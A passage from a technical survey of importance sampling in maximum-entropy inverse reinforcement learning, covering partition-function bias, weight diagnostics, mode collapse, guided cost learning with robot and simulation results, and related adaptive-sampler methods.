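In the toy problem under uniform sampling, the bias is 0.008 with 100 draws. With four draws, the formula gives 0.21, but the exact bias, computed over all possible sets of four, is 0.28. The formula is less accurate here because δ is no longer small. Since log Ẑ is subtracted in the likelihood, underestimating it makes the sampled likelihood too high by the same amount.

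This error affects the gradient because it changes with the reward. Doubling all four toy rewards raises the relative variance from 1.68 to 2.82, and halving them lowers it to 0.50. With a uniform sampler, the error therefore inflates the likelihood more for steeper rewards, so maximising the sampled likelihood tends to make the learned reward too steep.

Training on a fixed set of samples makes this worse. For any one reward, Ẑ may be too high or too low, but the optimiser compares many rewards and picks the one with the highest sampled likelihood. It thereby favours rewards for which these particular samples underestimate Z. In symbols,

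(average of max ℓ̂) ≥ max (average of ℓ̂) ≥ max ℓ

where each maximum is over rewards and each average is over sets of samples. The second inequality is the Jensen bias, and the first is the effect of choosing the reward and estimating its Z with the same samples. It is the same overfitting that makes a model's training error lower than its error on new data, except that here the learner overfits to the alternatives as well as to the demonstrations.

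Re-estimating log Ẑ under the finished reward with new samples shows how much of the error comes from fitting the reward to the training samples. If the estimate rises by 3, the training log-likelihood was too high by about 3 per demonstration. Drawing new samples at every update prevents the optimiser from fitting the reward to one particular set, but the Jensen bias remains, and new draws from the same q are likely to miss the same regions.

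### When the reward weights run to infinity

With a linear reward, a geometric condition determines whether the sampled likelihood has a maximum at all. The gradient is

f̃ − Σ w̃ⱼ f(τⱼ)

where f̃ is the demonstrations' average feature vector. The normalised weights are positive and sum to one, so the second term always lies inside the convex hull of the sampled feature vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. With two features, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the sampled points.

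If f̃ lies outside the hull, the gradient can never reach zero. For some direction v, v·f̃ exceeds the largest v·f(τⱼ) by a gap g > 0. Moving the reward weights a distance k along v raises the first term of the sampled likelihood by k v·f̃ and the estimate of log Z by at most k(v·f̃ − g). The likelihood therefore rises by at least kg. Since k can be arbitrarily large, the likelihood has no maximum, and without regularisation the reward weights grow without limit.

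The density corrections don't affect this condition, because they change where in the hull the weighted average lies for a given reward but can't move it outside. If f̃ lies in the interior, a maximum with finite reward weights exists. If f̃ lies on the edge, the likelihood stays bounded but some reward weights still grow without bound.

The 50-step example fails the test badly. Let the only feature be the total squared deviation, and let σ be 1. The demonstrations average about 50, while the lowest of 1,000 samples from the wide sampler is typically a little under 100. Only about one draw in 80 million falls below 50. The learner can therefore always improve the fit by penalising deviation more, even beyond the true penalty of 1/2 per unit of the feature.

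Checking each feature's range separately is not enough. If three samples have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), a demonstration average f̃ = (0.7, 0.7) is within the range of both features but outside the triangle formed by the samples. The two features sum to 1.4 for the demonstrations and at most 1 for the samples, so both reward weights grow together. Before training, a linear program can test whether f̃ is in the convex hull of the sample features by searching for non-negative sample weights that sum to one and reproduce f̃.

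The test becomes harder to pass as the number of features d grows. With fewer than d + 1 samples, the hull has no interior. Even if the sampled features scatter symmetrically around the expert's averages, Wendel's theorem implies that the hull needs 2d samples to have an even chance of containing those averages. The ball-in-a-cup task, with 290 reward weights, would need 580 trajectories for an even chance.

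Regularisation keeps the reward weights finite but may determine their size. With a regulariser of λ/2 times the squared weight, the learned penalty on deviation in the 50-step example settles near the gap divided by λ. For a gap of 47, the penalty is about 47 with λ = 1 and 4.7 with λ = 10, and both values reflect λ more than the expert's behaviour. The thresholds in relative-entropy IRL prevent divergence only if some reweighting of the samples satisfies them, which here would require a threshold above 47.

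A neural-network reward is even more prone to this failure, since it can raise the demonstrations' scores without raising any sample's score. Finn and colleagues found that with small batches the sampled objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice", unless they added the demonstrations to the sample set. Small batches probably make the problem more frequent because a few samples span a smaller hull than the full set.

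### Reading the weights

A learner usually doesn't know the true Z, so it has to judge the estimate from the weights. The simplest check is the effective sample size, but this is estimated from the same samples it is meant to check. We can see this in the toy problem by comparing four uniform draws that include τ₁ once with the earlier set that missed it.

| Draws | Weights | Estimate of Z (true value 24.80) | Estimated effective sample size |
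|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ once, zero-reward trajectories three times | 80.34, 4, 4, 4 | 23.1 | 1.3 |
| τ₂ once, zero-reward trajectories three times | 10.87, 4, 4, 4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

The set with the much better estimate has the lower effective sample size. So a high value may only mean that the samples missed the large weights, though a low value is still a reason for caution.

Chatterjee and Diaconis criticise the related practice of stopping when the estimated variance of the average falls below a tolerance. They prove that for any tolerance, some sample size that depends only on the tolerance will probably pass this check, however poorly q matches p. Their bound on that size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the proof shows a flaw only in principle. They also give a practical example, equivalent to trajectories of 100 steps with two actions, where the sampler picks each action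 half the time and the model picks the first action 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at all sample sizes up to a million, even where the actual error was large. They think self-normalised measures, such as effective sample size, may share the flaw, but have not proved it.

They propose using the largest weight's share of the total instead. The learner draws several sets of the same size, computes max w/Σw for each, and averages the results. If the average is below a threshold such as 0.01, the sample size is probably sufficient. This worked well in the two-action example. They also tried it on a problem from Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to count the paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid without visiting any point twice. This count, about 1.6 × 10²⁴, is a partition function in which every path has a reward of zero. The average share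 was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples, began to shrink noticeably around 10,000, and was tiny at 100,000. The main drawback is having to draw many sets, which is a minor burden in a simulator but a serious one on a physical robot.

Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights (95 of them in a sample of 1,000). Its shape parameter k measures how heavy the upper tail is. The average of wʳ is finite for powers r below 1/k.

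- Below 0.5, the variance is finite and the usual central limit theorem applies.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but estimates with smoothed weights still converge at a useful rate.
- Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical, and the error estimates are unreliable.
- At 1 or above, even the mean of the fitted tail is infinite.

For a Gaussian sampler whose variance s² is smaller than the target's variance σ², the exact value is k = 1 − s²/σ². It reaches 0.5 at s² = σ²/2, where the variance of the weights becomes infinite. The exact k is the same for one step as for 50, so it does not reflect the horizon. The fitted k can be more informative because it describes the tail at the actual sample size. In one simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, three different pairs of target and sampler all gave a fitted k of about 0.65 with 100 draws. With many more draws, the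 values were 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28.

Multiplying all weights by a constant leaves k unchanged, as *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) notes, so the learner can compute k without knowing Z. Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a separate k for each quantity of interest. In inverse reinforcement learning, that would mean fitting the tail of the weight times each feature, since the estimated average of a feature that is large in the tail can be much noisier than the estimate of Z.

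### Healthy weights from a sampler that misses a mode

A distribution may have several modes, or separate regions of high probability. For example, a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, with little probability in between. If the sampler has learned to pass only on the right, and samples those trajectories with the correct relative frequencies, then q is proportional to p on every trajectory it draws, so the weights are all equal and every check based on them gives a perfect result.

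*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) demonstrates this with a target that has eight modes in 16 dimensions. The sampler matched only one mode, which held 12.9 per cent of the probability, yet its effective sample size was between 98 and nearly 100 per cent of the number of draws because the weights were nearly constant at 0.129 times Z. The resulting estimate of log Z would be too low by about 2.05. Trained normalising flows, which are invertible neural networks with a computable density, had the same problem. They covered two of the eight modes and missed 78 to 87 per cent of the probability, but their effective sample sizes were 91 to 97 per cent of the number of draws.

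More draws may not help either. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a uniform sampler on N points and a target that puts just over half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly. With a million points and 10,000 draws, the sampler misses the heavy point 99 per cent of the time. When it does, all the weights are identical, the largest is 0.0001 of the total, and the estimate of Z is half its true value. Finn and colleagues warn of high variance when q fails to cover high-reward trajectories, but that variance may show only across repeated sets of samples.

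*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) distinguishes an effective sample size computed from the sampler's own draws, which is insensitive to missing modes, from one computed with draws from the target p, which is sensitive to them but often very hard to obtain. In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrations are already available, and they are approximately draws from p once the reward fits well.

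*Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) contains a formula that a learner could adapt to detect missing trajectories. The learner would average q(τ)/exp(R(τ)) over draws from the target to estimate 1/Z, then multiply the result by the usual estimate Ẑ. The product is close to the share of the target's probability that the sampler covers, so it is close to one when the sampler covers the whole target.

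In the toy problem, Ẑ converges to 4.72 for the sampler that never produces τ₁. If that sampler draws the other three trajectories equally often, the product computed from the ten earlier demonstrations is 0.27, while the true coverage is 0.19. For the uniform sampler, which covers every trajectory, the product is 1.29. These estimates are noisy, but they are clear enough to tell the two samplers apart. The check requires the probability that the learner's own policy would have taken the demonstrated actions, which the learner can compute if the demonstrations include actions. The check cannot detect a mode that is missing from both the demonstrations and the samples, and a flexible reward can take any value there.

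### Clipping, smoothing and tempering

Vehtari and colleagues describe a clipping rule by Edward Ionides that caps each weight at √M times the average weight. This guarantees a finite variance but biases the estimate downwards. In the toy set with weights 80.34, 4, 4 and 4, the cap is 46.2, and the estimate of Z falls from 23.1 to 14.5. Clipping therefore adds to the downward bias that log Ẑ already has. The rule is also less effective when one weight is extremely large, because that weight raises the average and therefore the cap, leaving other large weights unclipped.

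The effect on the reward depends on how the program applies the cap. If it differentiates min(w, C) with a fixed cap C, a clipped trajectory has a derivative of zero, so nothing pushes its reward down, even though that reward most needs lowering. Capping the normalised weights instead keeps a limited push but shrinks the range of values the weighted feature average can reach. Suppose a feature equals 1 for one of five samples and 0 for the rest, and the demonstrations average 0.5. The convex hull of the sampled features contains 0.5, so the fitted reward weight is finite without clipping. If no sample may hold more than 30 per cent of the total weight, the average can't exceed 0.3, and the reward weight grows without bound.

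Pareto smoothing replaces each of the largest weights with the value that the fitted tail distribution predicts for its rank, capped at the largest original weight. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, this had a smaller error than plain or truncated weights in almost all cases, and less bias than truncation. All three methods eventually failed as the number of dimensions rose towards 64. A further disadvantage for reward learning is that a trajectory's contribution to the update depends partly on its rank among the samples, so the update is no longer the exact gradient of the sampled likelihood.

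Tempering raises every weight to a power α between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more even. The weighted averages then converge to averages under a distribution proportional to

q(τ)^(1−α) · exp(αR(τ))

With α = 1 this is the model p, and with α = 0 it is the sampler. If the expert follows exp(R*(τ))/Z and the reward is flexible, fitting this distribution to plenty of demonstrations gives

R(τ) = [R*(τ) − (1 − α) log q(τ)] / α + constant

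For α = 1/2 and a uniform sampler, the toy rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0 become 6, 2, 0 and 0. With the mostly-B sampler, they become 8.2, 4.2, 0 and 0. This happens because part of the sampler's density enters the reward, as it does without a density correction. If α and q are known, this bias can be removed by computing αR + (1 − α) log q, where R is the learned reward.

For a fixed reward, tempering reduces the variance. In the 50-step example with the wide sampler, a power of 1/2 cuts the relative second moment at the true reward from 9.5 × 10⁸ to about 70,000. But much of this benefit disappears during training. The learner makes the reward steeper until the weighted samples match the demonstrations, and matching them requires the same weights with or without tempering. Substituting the fitted reward into the tempered weight gives, up to a constant, exp(R*(τ))/q(τ), the untempered weight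 at the true reward. Tempering can still steady the early updates if α rises to 1 later, but the weights at the end of training can be nearly equal only if q is close to the expert's distribution.

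## Guided cost learning: retraining the sampler as the cost changes

Guided cost learning keeps the density correction and moves the sampling distribution q towards the model's distribution during training. Finn and colleagues designed it for robots with unknown dynamics and for costs that a neural network computes from the robot's state. With costs in place of rewards, the model is p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z.

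### One cycle of the algorithm

The algorithm alternates between fitting the cost and improving a controller, the policy that produces the samples:

1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the current controller and record a few trajectories (five per round in the simulated experiments).
3. Add them to the trajectories from all earlier rounds.
4. Update the cost network with a series of gradient steps, each on a random batch of demonstrations and pooled trajectories.
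5. Improve the controller by one limited step under the new cost, using only the newest trajectories.
6. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep both the cost and the controller.

Most earlier methods solved a whole planning problem between cost updates. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost during a single run of policy search. Gleave and Toyer explain that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each cost update can be enough, because importance weights correct for the gap between the controller and the soft-optimal policy. If that gap grows too large, though, the weights become uneven and the correction fails.

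The controller draws each action from a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of the current state, with separate coefficients for every time step. To improve the controller, the learner first fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the recorded transitions. It then applies the linear-quadratic regulator, which finds the best controller for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. A handful of trajectories gives little data for a hundred regressions, so the learner uses a cruder model, fitted to all the transitions so far, as a prior. Guided cost learning therefore models the dynamics, but only near its own trajectories and only from its own data.

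The regulator may return a controller far from the old one, where the fitted dynamics no longer hold. The learner therefore requires KL(q ‖ q_old) ≤ ε, which also keeps the controller from over-optimising for a poor early cost. It adjusts ε by comparing the predicted improvement with the actual one. Because the cost changes between rounds, Finn and colleagues measure both improvements with the previous cost. Their appendix says the step maximises expected cost, which must be a typo for "minimises".

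### What the controller step minimises

The controller should produce cheap trajectories without always producing the same one. The version of the step that suits maximum-entropy learning minimises the expected cost minus the entropy of q. Finn, Christiano and colleagues note that this is equivalent to minimising the relative entropy between q and the model. Substituting p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z into its definition shows why:

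KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(τ) log [q(τ)/p(τ)] = Σ q(τ) c(τ) + Σ q(τ) log q(τ) + log Z

The first term is the expected cost, and the second is the negative entropy. The third does not depend on q, so the learner can minimise the expression without knowing Z. If q can take any form, the minimum is at q = p, the ideal sampler.

The limit on the step size makes the controller cover only part of the distance. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives

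q_new(τ) ∝ q_old(τ)^α · exp(−c(τ))^(1−α)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for a tighter limit. For example, if the old sampler is a Gaussian with variance 4 and the model is a Gaussian with the same mean and variance 1, a step with α = 1/2 gives a variance of 1.6.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues say this training aims to minimise the variance of the importance-sampling estimate. The relative variance of a single weight is Σ p(τ)²/q(τ) − 1, which differs from KL(q ‖ p). Both are zero when q = p, but they can rank imperfect samplers in opposite orders. In the toy problem, KL(q ‖ p) is 0.82 for the uniform sampler and 0.21 for a sampler that always draws τ₁. The second sampler is much better by KL, even though it never draws the other three trajectories and always estimates Z as 20.09 instead of 24.80.

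KL(q ‖ p) averages over trajectories from q, so a region that q never visits adds nothing to it. KL(p ‖ q) averages over trajectories from p, so it grows very large if q gives almost no probability to a region where p has substantial probability. KL(p ‖ q) largely determines how many samples an accurate estimate needs.

Suppose the driver in the earlier example is equally likely to pass the obstacle on either side. Let the sideways position follow an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and let the sampler be a single Gaussian.

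| Sampler | KL(q ‖ p) | KL(p ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Right side only: mean 5, variance 1 | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| Both sides: mean 0, variance 26 | 3.7 | 0.94 |

Whenever a task has two distinct solutions from the same starting state, a linear-Gaussian controller can either fit one solution closely or spread out to cover both. Guided cost learning would choose the first sampler, but the second is far better for estimating Z.

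For a controller that someone intends to run, the first choice is right, since the second would often steer it into the obstacle. Finn, Christiano and colleagues defend this mode-seeking behaviour because, although it produces less variety, it avoids the implausible in-between behaviour that results from fitting too simple a model to every mode. The difficulty is that guided cost learning uses one distribution both as the learned behaviour and as the sampler for Z.

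### Pooling trajectories from successive controllers

Robot trajectories are expensive, so the learner keeps the old ones. Each came from a different controller, and the natural choice would be to divide by the density of the controller that produced it. Finn and colleagues instead use a fusion distribution, the average density over all k controllers:

q̄(τ) = (1/k) Σ qᵢ(τ)

The importance weight of a trajectory becomes exp(−c(τ))/q̄(τ), regardless of which controller drew it. Defining q̄ as the simple average of the controllers' densities is correct if each controller contributed the same number of trajectories. Otherwise, each density should be weighted in proportion to the number of trajectories its controller contributed.

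In the toy problem, suppose half the samples come from the mostly-B sampler and half from the mostly-A sampler. The mostly-B sampler draws τ₁ with probability 0.05, and the mostly-A sampler draws it with probability 0.45. If the weights use only the probability from the sampler that drew the trajectory, τ₁ has a weight of 402 when it comes from the mostly-B sampler and 45 when it comes from the mostly-A sampler. The fusion distribution averages the two probabilities, which gives 0.25 for every trajectory, so τ₁ always has a weight of 80. The average relative variance per draw falls from 6.5 to 1.2.

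Old trajectories are still not always worth including. In this example, M draws from the mostly-A sampler alone give Ẑ a relative variance of 0.55/M. Adding M draws from the mostly-B sampler raises it slightly, to 0.62/M. Pooling mainly improves coverage, because an earlier, more random controller may have visited places that the current one no longer visits.

### Adding demonstrations to the samples

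Finn and colleagues add the demonstrations in each batch to the sampled trajectories to stop the sampled objective from becoming unbounded. The demonstrations then appear in both terms of the likelihood.

A short argument shows why this works. Let τ_b be the demonstration with the highest reward in a batch, and let M be the number of trajectories in the combined sample. The estimate Ẑ includes the term exp(R(τ_b))/(M·q̄(τ_b)), so log Ẑ is at least

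R(τ_b) − log M − log q̄(τ_b)

The average reward of the demonstrations is at most R(τ_b). The sampled log-likelihood is this average minus the log of the estimated partition function, so it can't exceed log M + log q̄(τ_b) for any setting of the network's weights.

The earlier set of four uniform draws, which missed τ₁, shows the effect on the gradient. To weight the ten demonstrations, the learner needs the density of the process that produced them. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest, as one option, using the current model for this density. The calculation below does so and weights each density in proportion to its number of trajectories.

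| Trajectory | Gradient from four samples | Gradient with demonstrations added | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | +0.70 | +0.004 | −0.11 |
| τ₂ | −0.28 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| τ₃ | −0.25 | +0.004 | +0.06 |
| τ₄ | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The estimate of Z improves from 5.7 to 22.2, and the runaway push on τ₁ disappears. But the gradient is now close to zero, even though the model still gives τ₁ too much probability. Ten of the fourteen trajectories are demonstrations, so the weighted sample closely resembles the data it is compared with. Adding demonstrations therefore prevents divergence, but the learner still needs good samples from the controller to find the right cost.

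On the robot, Finn and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from a single Gaussian distribution over trajectories and estimate its mean and variance. This is a rough guess, because seven torques at 100 time steps make 700 numbers, and 30 demonstrations can't determine all the correlations between them. It is also a poor guess if the demonstrator used two distinct strategies. In the obstacle example, a single fitted Gaussian gives a demonstration at 5 about a quarter of its true density, so that demonstration's weight could be up to four times too large. Such errors can compound over many time steps.

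### The point-mass test

Finn and colleagues tested whether the method recovers a known distribution by simulating a point mass that moves to the origin from four starting positions. They drew 40 demonstrations from linear-Gaussian distributions and measured the KL divergence between the learned controller's trajectories and the true ones, summed over 100 time steps.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
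| True density used for the demonstrations | KL divergence of 230.66 |
| Estimated Gaussian density for the demonstrations | KL divergence of 272.71 |
| No importance weights for demonstrations or samples | Mean about right, variance much too large |
| No entropy term in the controller step | Mean about right, variance of zero |

The Gaussian guess raised the divergence by only 18 per cent, but this was an easy case for it because the true distribution from each starting position was Gaussian.

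Finn and colleagues describe the first result as very close to the true distribution. That seems generous, since the divergence amounts to 2.3 per time step. If the whole error were in the mean of one number per step, that mean would be off by more than two standard deviations. If the divergence between the model and the sampler, in the direction that matters for Z, were equally large, estimating Z would take something like 10¹⁰⁰ trajectories. The experiment doesn't measure that divergence, but it gives little reason to think that the estimate of Z was accurate.

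The zero variance in the last row is what theory predicts. Without the entropy term, the best controller always produces the cheapest trajectory.

An idealised calculation explains the excess variance in the third row. Suppose the sampler always matches the current cost, so q(τ) ∝ exp(−c(τ)), and the learner omits the factor 1/q. As with a fixed sampler, it then fits q(τ)exp(−c(τ)) to the demonstrations. This product is now proportional to exp(−2c(τ)). If the expert follows exp(−c*(τ))/Z, the two agree when

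c(τ) = c*(τ)/2 + constant

The learner converges to half the true cost. For a true cost of x²/2, the expert's deviations have variance 1, while the sampler samples from a density proportional to exp(−x²/4), which has variance 2. In the toy problem, the learned rewards are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the sampler draws τ₁ 55 per cent of the time instead of 81 per cent.

The learner reaches this point only if it changes the cost gradually. If it refits the cost completely in every round, it oscillates. Starting from a uniform sampler, the first fit recovers the true rewards. The sampler then matches the expert, so the next fit gives a reward of zero everywhere, which makes the sampler uniform again. Pooling old trajectories and limiting the controller step both dampen this oscillation.

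### Comparisons in simulation

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative-entropy IRL and path-integral IRL on three simulated tasks: moving a point around obstacles in a plane, reaching for a target among obstacles with a three-link arm, and pushing a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint, torque-controlled arm. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known cost.

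"Guided Cost Learning" extended the two older methods to neural-network costs, so the comparison tested differences in sampling more than differences in the form of the reward. To learn the cost, those methods drew all their samples from either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. They then used further samples to optimise a policy for the learned cost.

Guided cost learning generally did better than the older methods, especially on the harder tasks. Giving the older methods more samples mostly did not help, because every extra sample came from the same distribution. This fits the analysis of missing trajectories, though the results are averages over only four runs from four test positions.

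The cost network also had a good deal of structure built in. Its form is

c(x, u) = ‖Ay + b‖² + w‖u‖²

where y is a vector of features that the network computes from the state x, u is the vector of torques, and w is fixed in advance. Training starts with features that copy the state, so the initial cost is quadratic in it. The networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters.

Two penalties restrict the cost further. The first penalises sudden changes in the cost's slope by squaring its second difference along each trajectory. The second is meant to make the cost fall steadily along a demonstration, although the printed formula penalises only rises of more than one unit per step. The first penalty improved the results in every setting that Finn and colleagues tested, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The second helped in three of the four settings.

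Gleave and Toyer conclude that the method needs several such tricks to work in practice, and that the cost's form and penalties suit goal-reaching tasks. A distance-like cost that changes smoothly rules out many of the errors that a poor estimate of Z would otherwise allow. The success in simulation is therefore evidence for the combination of cost design and adaptive sampling, and only partly for the adaptive sampler itself.

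### Dishes and almonds on the PR2

The physical experiments used a PR2, a research robot with two seven-joint arms. In the first task, it had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had tried writing a cost for this by hand, but the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. In the second, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, using camera images to locate the target cup. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm.

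For the plate task, the success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot placed the plate in the correct slot without breaking it. For pouring, it is the percentage of the 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. "Reoptimised" means that the robot trained a new policy on the learned cost after cost learning ended.

| Task and type of cost | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, reoptimised cost |
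|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Guided cost learning used fewer trajectories than relative-entropy IRL to learn the cost. It used 90 for the dish, against 100, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions, against 150 each. Both methods used the same type of network and the same penalties, and both started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. The adaptive sampler is therefore a plausible cause of the difference in results. The affine cost, which applies the same quadratic form directly to the state without learned features, was too simple for pouring under either method.

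The headline result of 84.7 per cent for pouring measures the controller's performance, not the quality of the learned cost. Relative-entropy IRL produces only a cost, so the fair comparison is between the two learned costs, with 34 per cent for guided cost learning and 10 per cent for relative-entropy IRL. The improvement is large, but a cost that gets only about five of fifteen almonds into the cup does not describe pouring satisfactorily. On the dish task, by contrast, the learned cost also worked for new target positions.

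Finn and colleagues attribute the gap to costs that explain the demonstrations only locally. The samples cluster around one way of doing the task, so the cost is unreliable elsewhere, and a new policy may enter those regions during training. The controller trained alongside the cost is less affected because, when it reaches a region where the cost is wrongly low, its trajectories are included in the next cost update, which raises the cost there.

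For difficult tasks, "Guided Cost Learning" suggests running cost learning again in each new situation and keeping the controller, discarding the cost if necessary. This works for imitation, but it gives up the learned cost, which is the main product for anyone who wants to know what the expert was optimising. The paper also suggests training on many situations in succession until the cost generalises better, but leaves this for future work.

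"Guided Cost Learning" found that learning a cost directly from image pixels was too underdetermined. Its experiments do not test a task with several distinct solutions from one starting state, where a linear-Gaussian sampler should do worst.

### Tree search as the sampler

A planner can adapt to a new reward without training a controller. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) used Monte Carlo tree search to plan for several interacting cars. The search simulates many possible futures from the current state s and estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a. It can do this for any reward, so each reward update immediately changes the sampler.

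A planner normally takes the action with the highest Q, which gives no useful density. Kurzer and colleagues instead draw the action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(κQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(κQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over the actions the search has explored, and κ controls how strongly the sampler prefers good ones. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives q(τ), which goes into the usual importance weight. The weights correct for the choice of κ, so the experimenters could set it by trial.

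In the toy problem, this sampler is nearly ideal. With κ = 1 and a search that finds the best reward available after each first choice, it goes to A with probability 0.95, while the soft policy does so with probability 0.92. Its weights have a relative variance of 0.02, compared with 1.68 for uniform sampling. Over longer horizons, the small mismatch at each step would compound.

Continuous actions complicate the density because the search explores only a finite set of them. The formula gives the probability of choosing an action from that set but leaves out the probability that the search explored that action. If exploration favours some accelerations, the learned reward probably reflects part of that preference, as it does when a method omits the density correction.

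Kurzer and colleagues ran tests in six traffic scenarios, such as merging into moving traffic, with 50 expert trajectories of 10.4 seconds for each scenario. The planner generated these trajectories, so the tests involved no human driving. They compared a linear reward and a small neural network with a reward they had tuned by hand over many days.

On average across the scenarios, trajectories were 1.06 metres closer to the expert's under the neural reward than under the hand-tuned one, and 0.39 metres closer under the linear reward. The cars reached their desired speed about 46 percentage points more often but their desired lane about 5 points less often. In one scenario, the linear reward raised the share of trajectories with a collision by 5 points. Training stalled at a mean distance from the expert of 1.98 metres with the linear reward and 1.30 metres with the neural one.

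Kurzer and colleagues suggest that a larger network might close this gap. The randomness of the search and the treatment of the other cars as part of the environment may also contribute to it. All the cars use the same reward parameters, so every reward update also changes the traffic in which the learner drives. The researchers did not find that this destabilised training.

### Adapting the sampler without weighting its trajectories

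If the sampler stays close to the model, all the weights are nearly equal, and the learner might as well omit them. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this to learn from demonstrations as they arrive. The log of an average in the likelihood stands in the way of such updates because it ties all the samples together. The method replaces it with an upper bound:

log [(1/M) Σ wⱼ] ≤ (1/M) Σ log wⱼ + K

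K depends on the smallest and largest weights that the cost network and sampler allow. Since log wⱼ = −c(τⱼ) − log q(τⱼ), and q is fixed during an update, minimising the bound reduces to minimising

(average cost of the demonstrations) − (average cost of the samples)

Every sampled trajectory now has the same influence. The learner can pair each new demonstration with one sample, update the cost and discard both.

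The bound is a weak justification because it may be far above the quantity it replaces. For example, if the largest possible weight is e²⁰ times the smallest, K is about 18.6. The likelihood gradient provides a better argument, because when q equals p, an unweighted average over samples is exactly the model average that the gradient requires.

This also shows why dropping the whole weight is safer than dropping only the density correction, 1/q. With an adaptive sampler, a learner that omits only 1/q arrives at half the true cost. If it omits both 1/q and exp(−c), it stops when the sampler matches the expert, which happens at the true cost if the sampler is ideal.

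The sampler in these experiments is model predictive path integral control, a planner that draws many control sequences at every time step and shifts its plan towards the low-cost ones. Its temperature was between 0.001 and 0.01, whereas the maximum-entropy model corresponds to a temperature of 1. The planner therefore strongly favours the lowest-cost sequences, and without importance weights nothing corrects for this. The learned cost may still rank trajectories well, but its size has no clear meaning as a maximum-entropy cost.

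The experimenters tested the method on standard control tasks, giving it one expert trajectory per task, without the expert's actions. The scores below are averages over all training episodes and 12 random seeds. A score of 1 corresponds to the expert's reward.

| Task | Guided cost learning | Recursive method |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | 0.25 | 0.68 |
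| HalfCheetah (running on two legs) | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| Hopper (hopping on one leg) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Averaging over the course of training favors fast learning as well as a good final result. In another task, a moving target had to infer the reward of a radar that was chasing it. Over five runs, a radar that followed the cost learned by the recursive method collected an average true reward of 925, compared with 423 for guided cost learning.

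These comparisons do not show that unweighted samples are better, because the methods also differed in other ways. The recursive method uses second-order updates, which take the curvature of the loss into account, while its competitors used a standard first-order optimiser. The experimenters also tuned the competitors' settings for the path-integral planner, then used that planner in place of the competitors' original policies. An experiment that changed only the weights would be more informative.

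Second-order updates limit the size of the network because the learner stores a matrix with one entry for every pair of parameters. The networks here had either two layers of 16 units or one layer of 128. For the 16,000-parameter network from the peg task, the matrix would take about 2 gigabytes. The experimenters propose approximations for larger networks but have not tested them.

### Reasoning in language models

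*rePIRL* (2026) applies an adaptive sampler to language models. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a process reward model from expert solutions without reward labels. This model scores the individual steps of a written solution. *rePIRL* trains a policy together with the reward and estimates the partition function from that policy's solutions. The policy need not be optimal for the current reward, so importance weights correct for the difference.

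Text suits this approach because adding a word to a text is deterministic, so the lottery problem does not arise as long as the model writes without outside tools. A language model also gives the exact probability of everything it writes, so the learner does not have to estimate the density of its samples. The main obstacle is length. If the log of the density ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token (a word or part of a word), its standard deviation over 1,000 tokens is about 3.2. Two solutions whose log ratios differ by that amount differ in weight by a factor of about 24, even though the sampler and the model nearly agree on every token.

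## From trajectory weights to discriminators and on-policy gradients

Guided cost learning computes an importance weight for each trajectory and averages the weights to estimate Z. Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved that a classifier trained to tell demonstrations from sampled trajectories can also estimate Z, without computing the weights explicitly. Some later methods applied the classifier to single actions, while others dropped the weights and sampled from a policy that follows the current reward closely.

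### A classifier with log Z as its bias

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network produces samples, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that a given item is real rather than generated. The generator trains to raise that probability for its samples. In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrations are the real items, and the sampler is the generator.

If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, its best possible output for a trajectory is p_E(τ)/(p_E(τ) + q(τ)), where p_E is the expert's distribution. A standard discriminator learns this ratio as a whole, so the right answer changes whenever the sampler does. But a learner that runs its own policy already knows q. Finn, Christiano and colleagues therefore insert q into the formula and learn only the expert's density, in maximum-entropy form:

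y(τ) = p̂(τ) / (p̂(τ) + q(τ)), where p̂(τ) = exp(R(τ) − b)

Here y(τ) is the discriminator's output and b is a single trainable number. The log odds are

log [y(τ) / (1 − y(τ))] = R(τ) − log q(τ) − b

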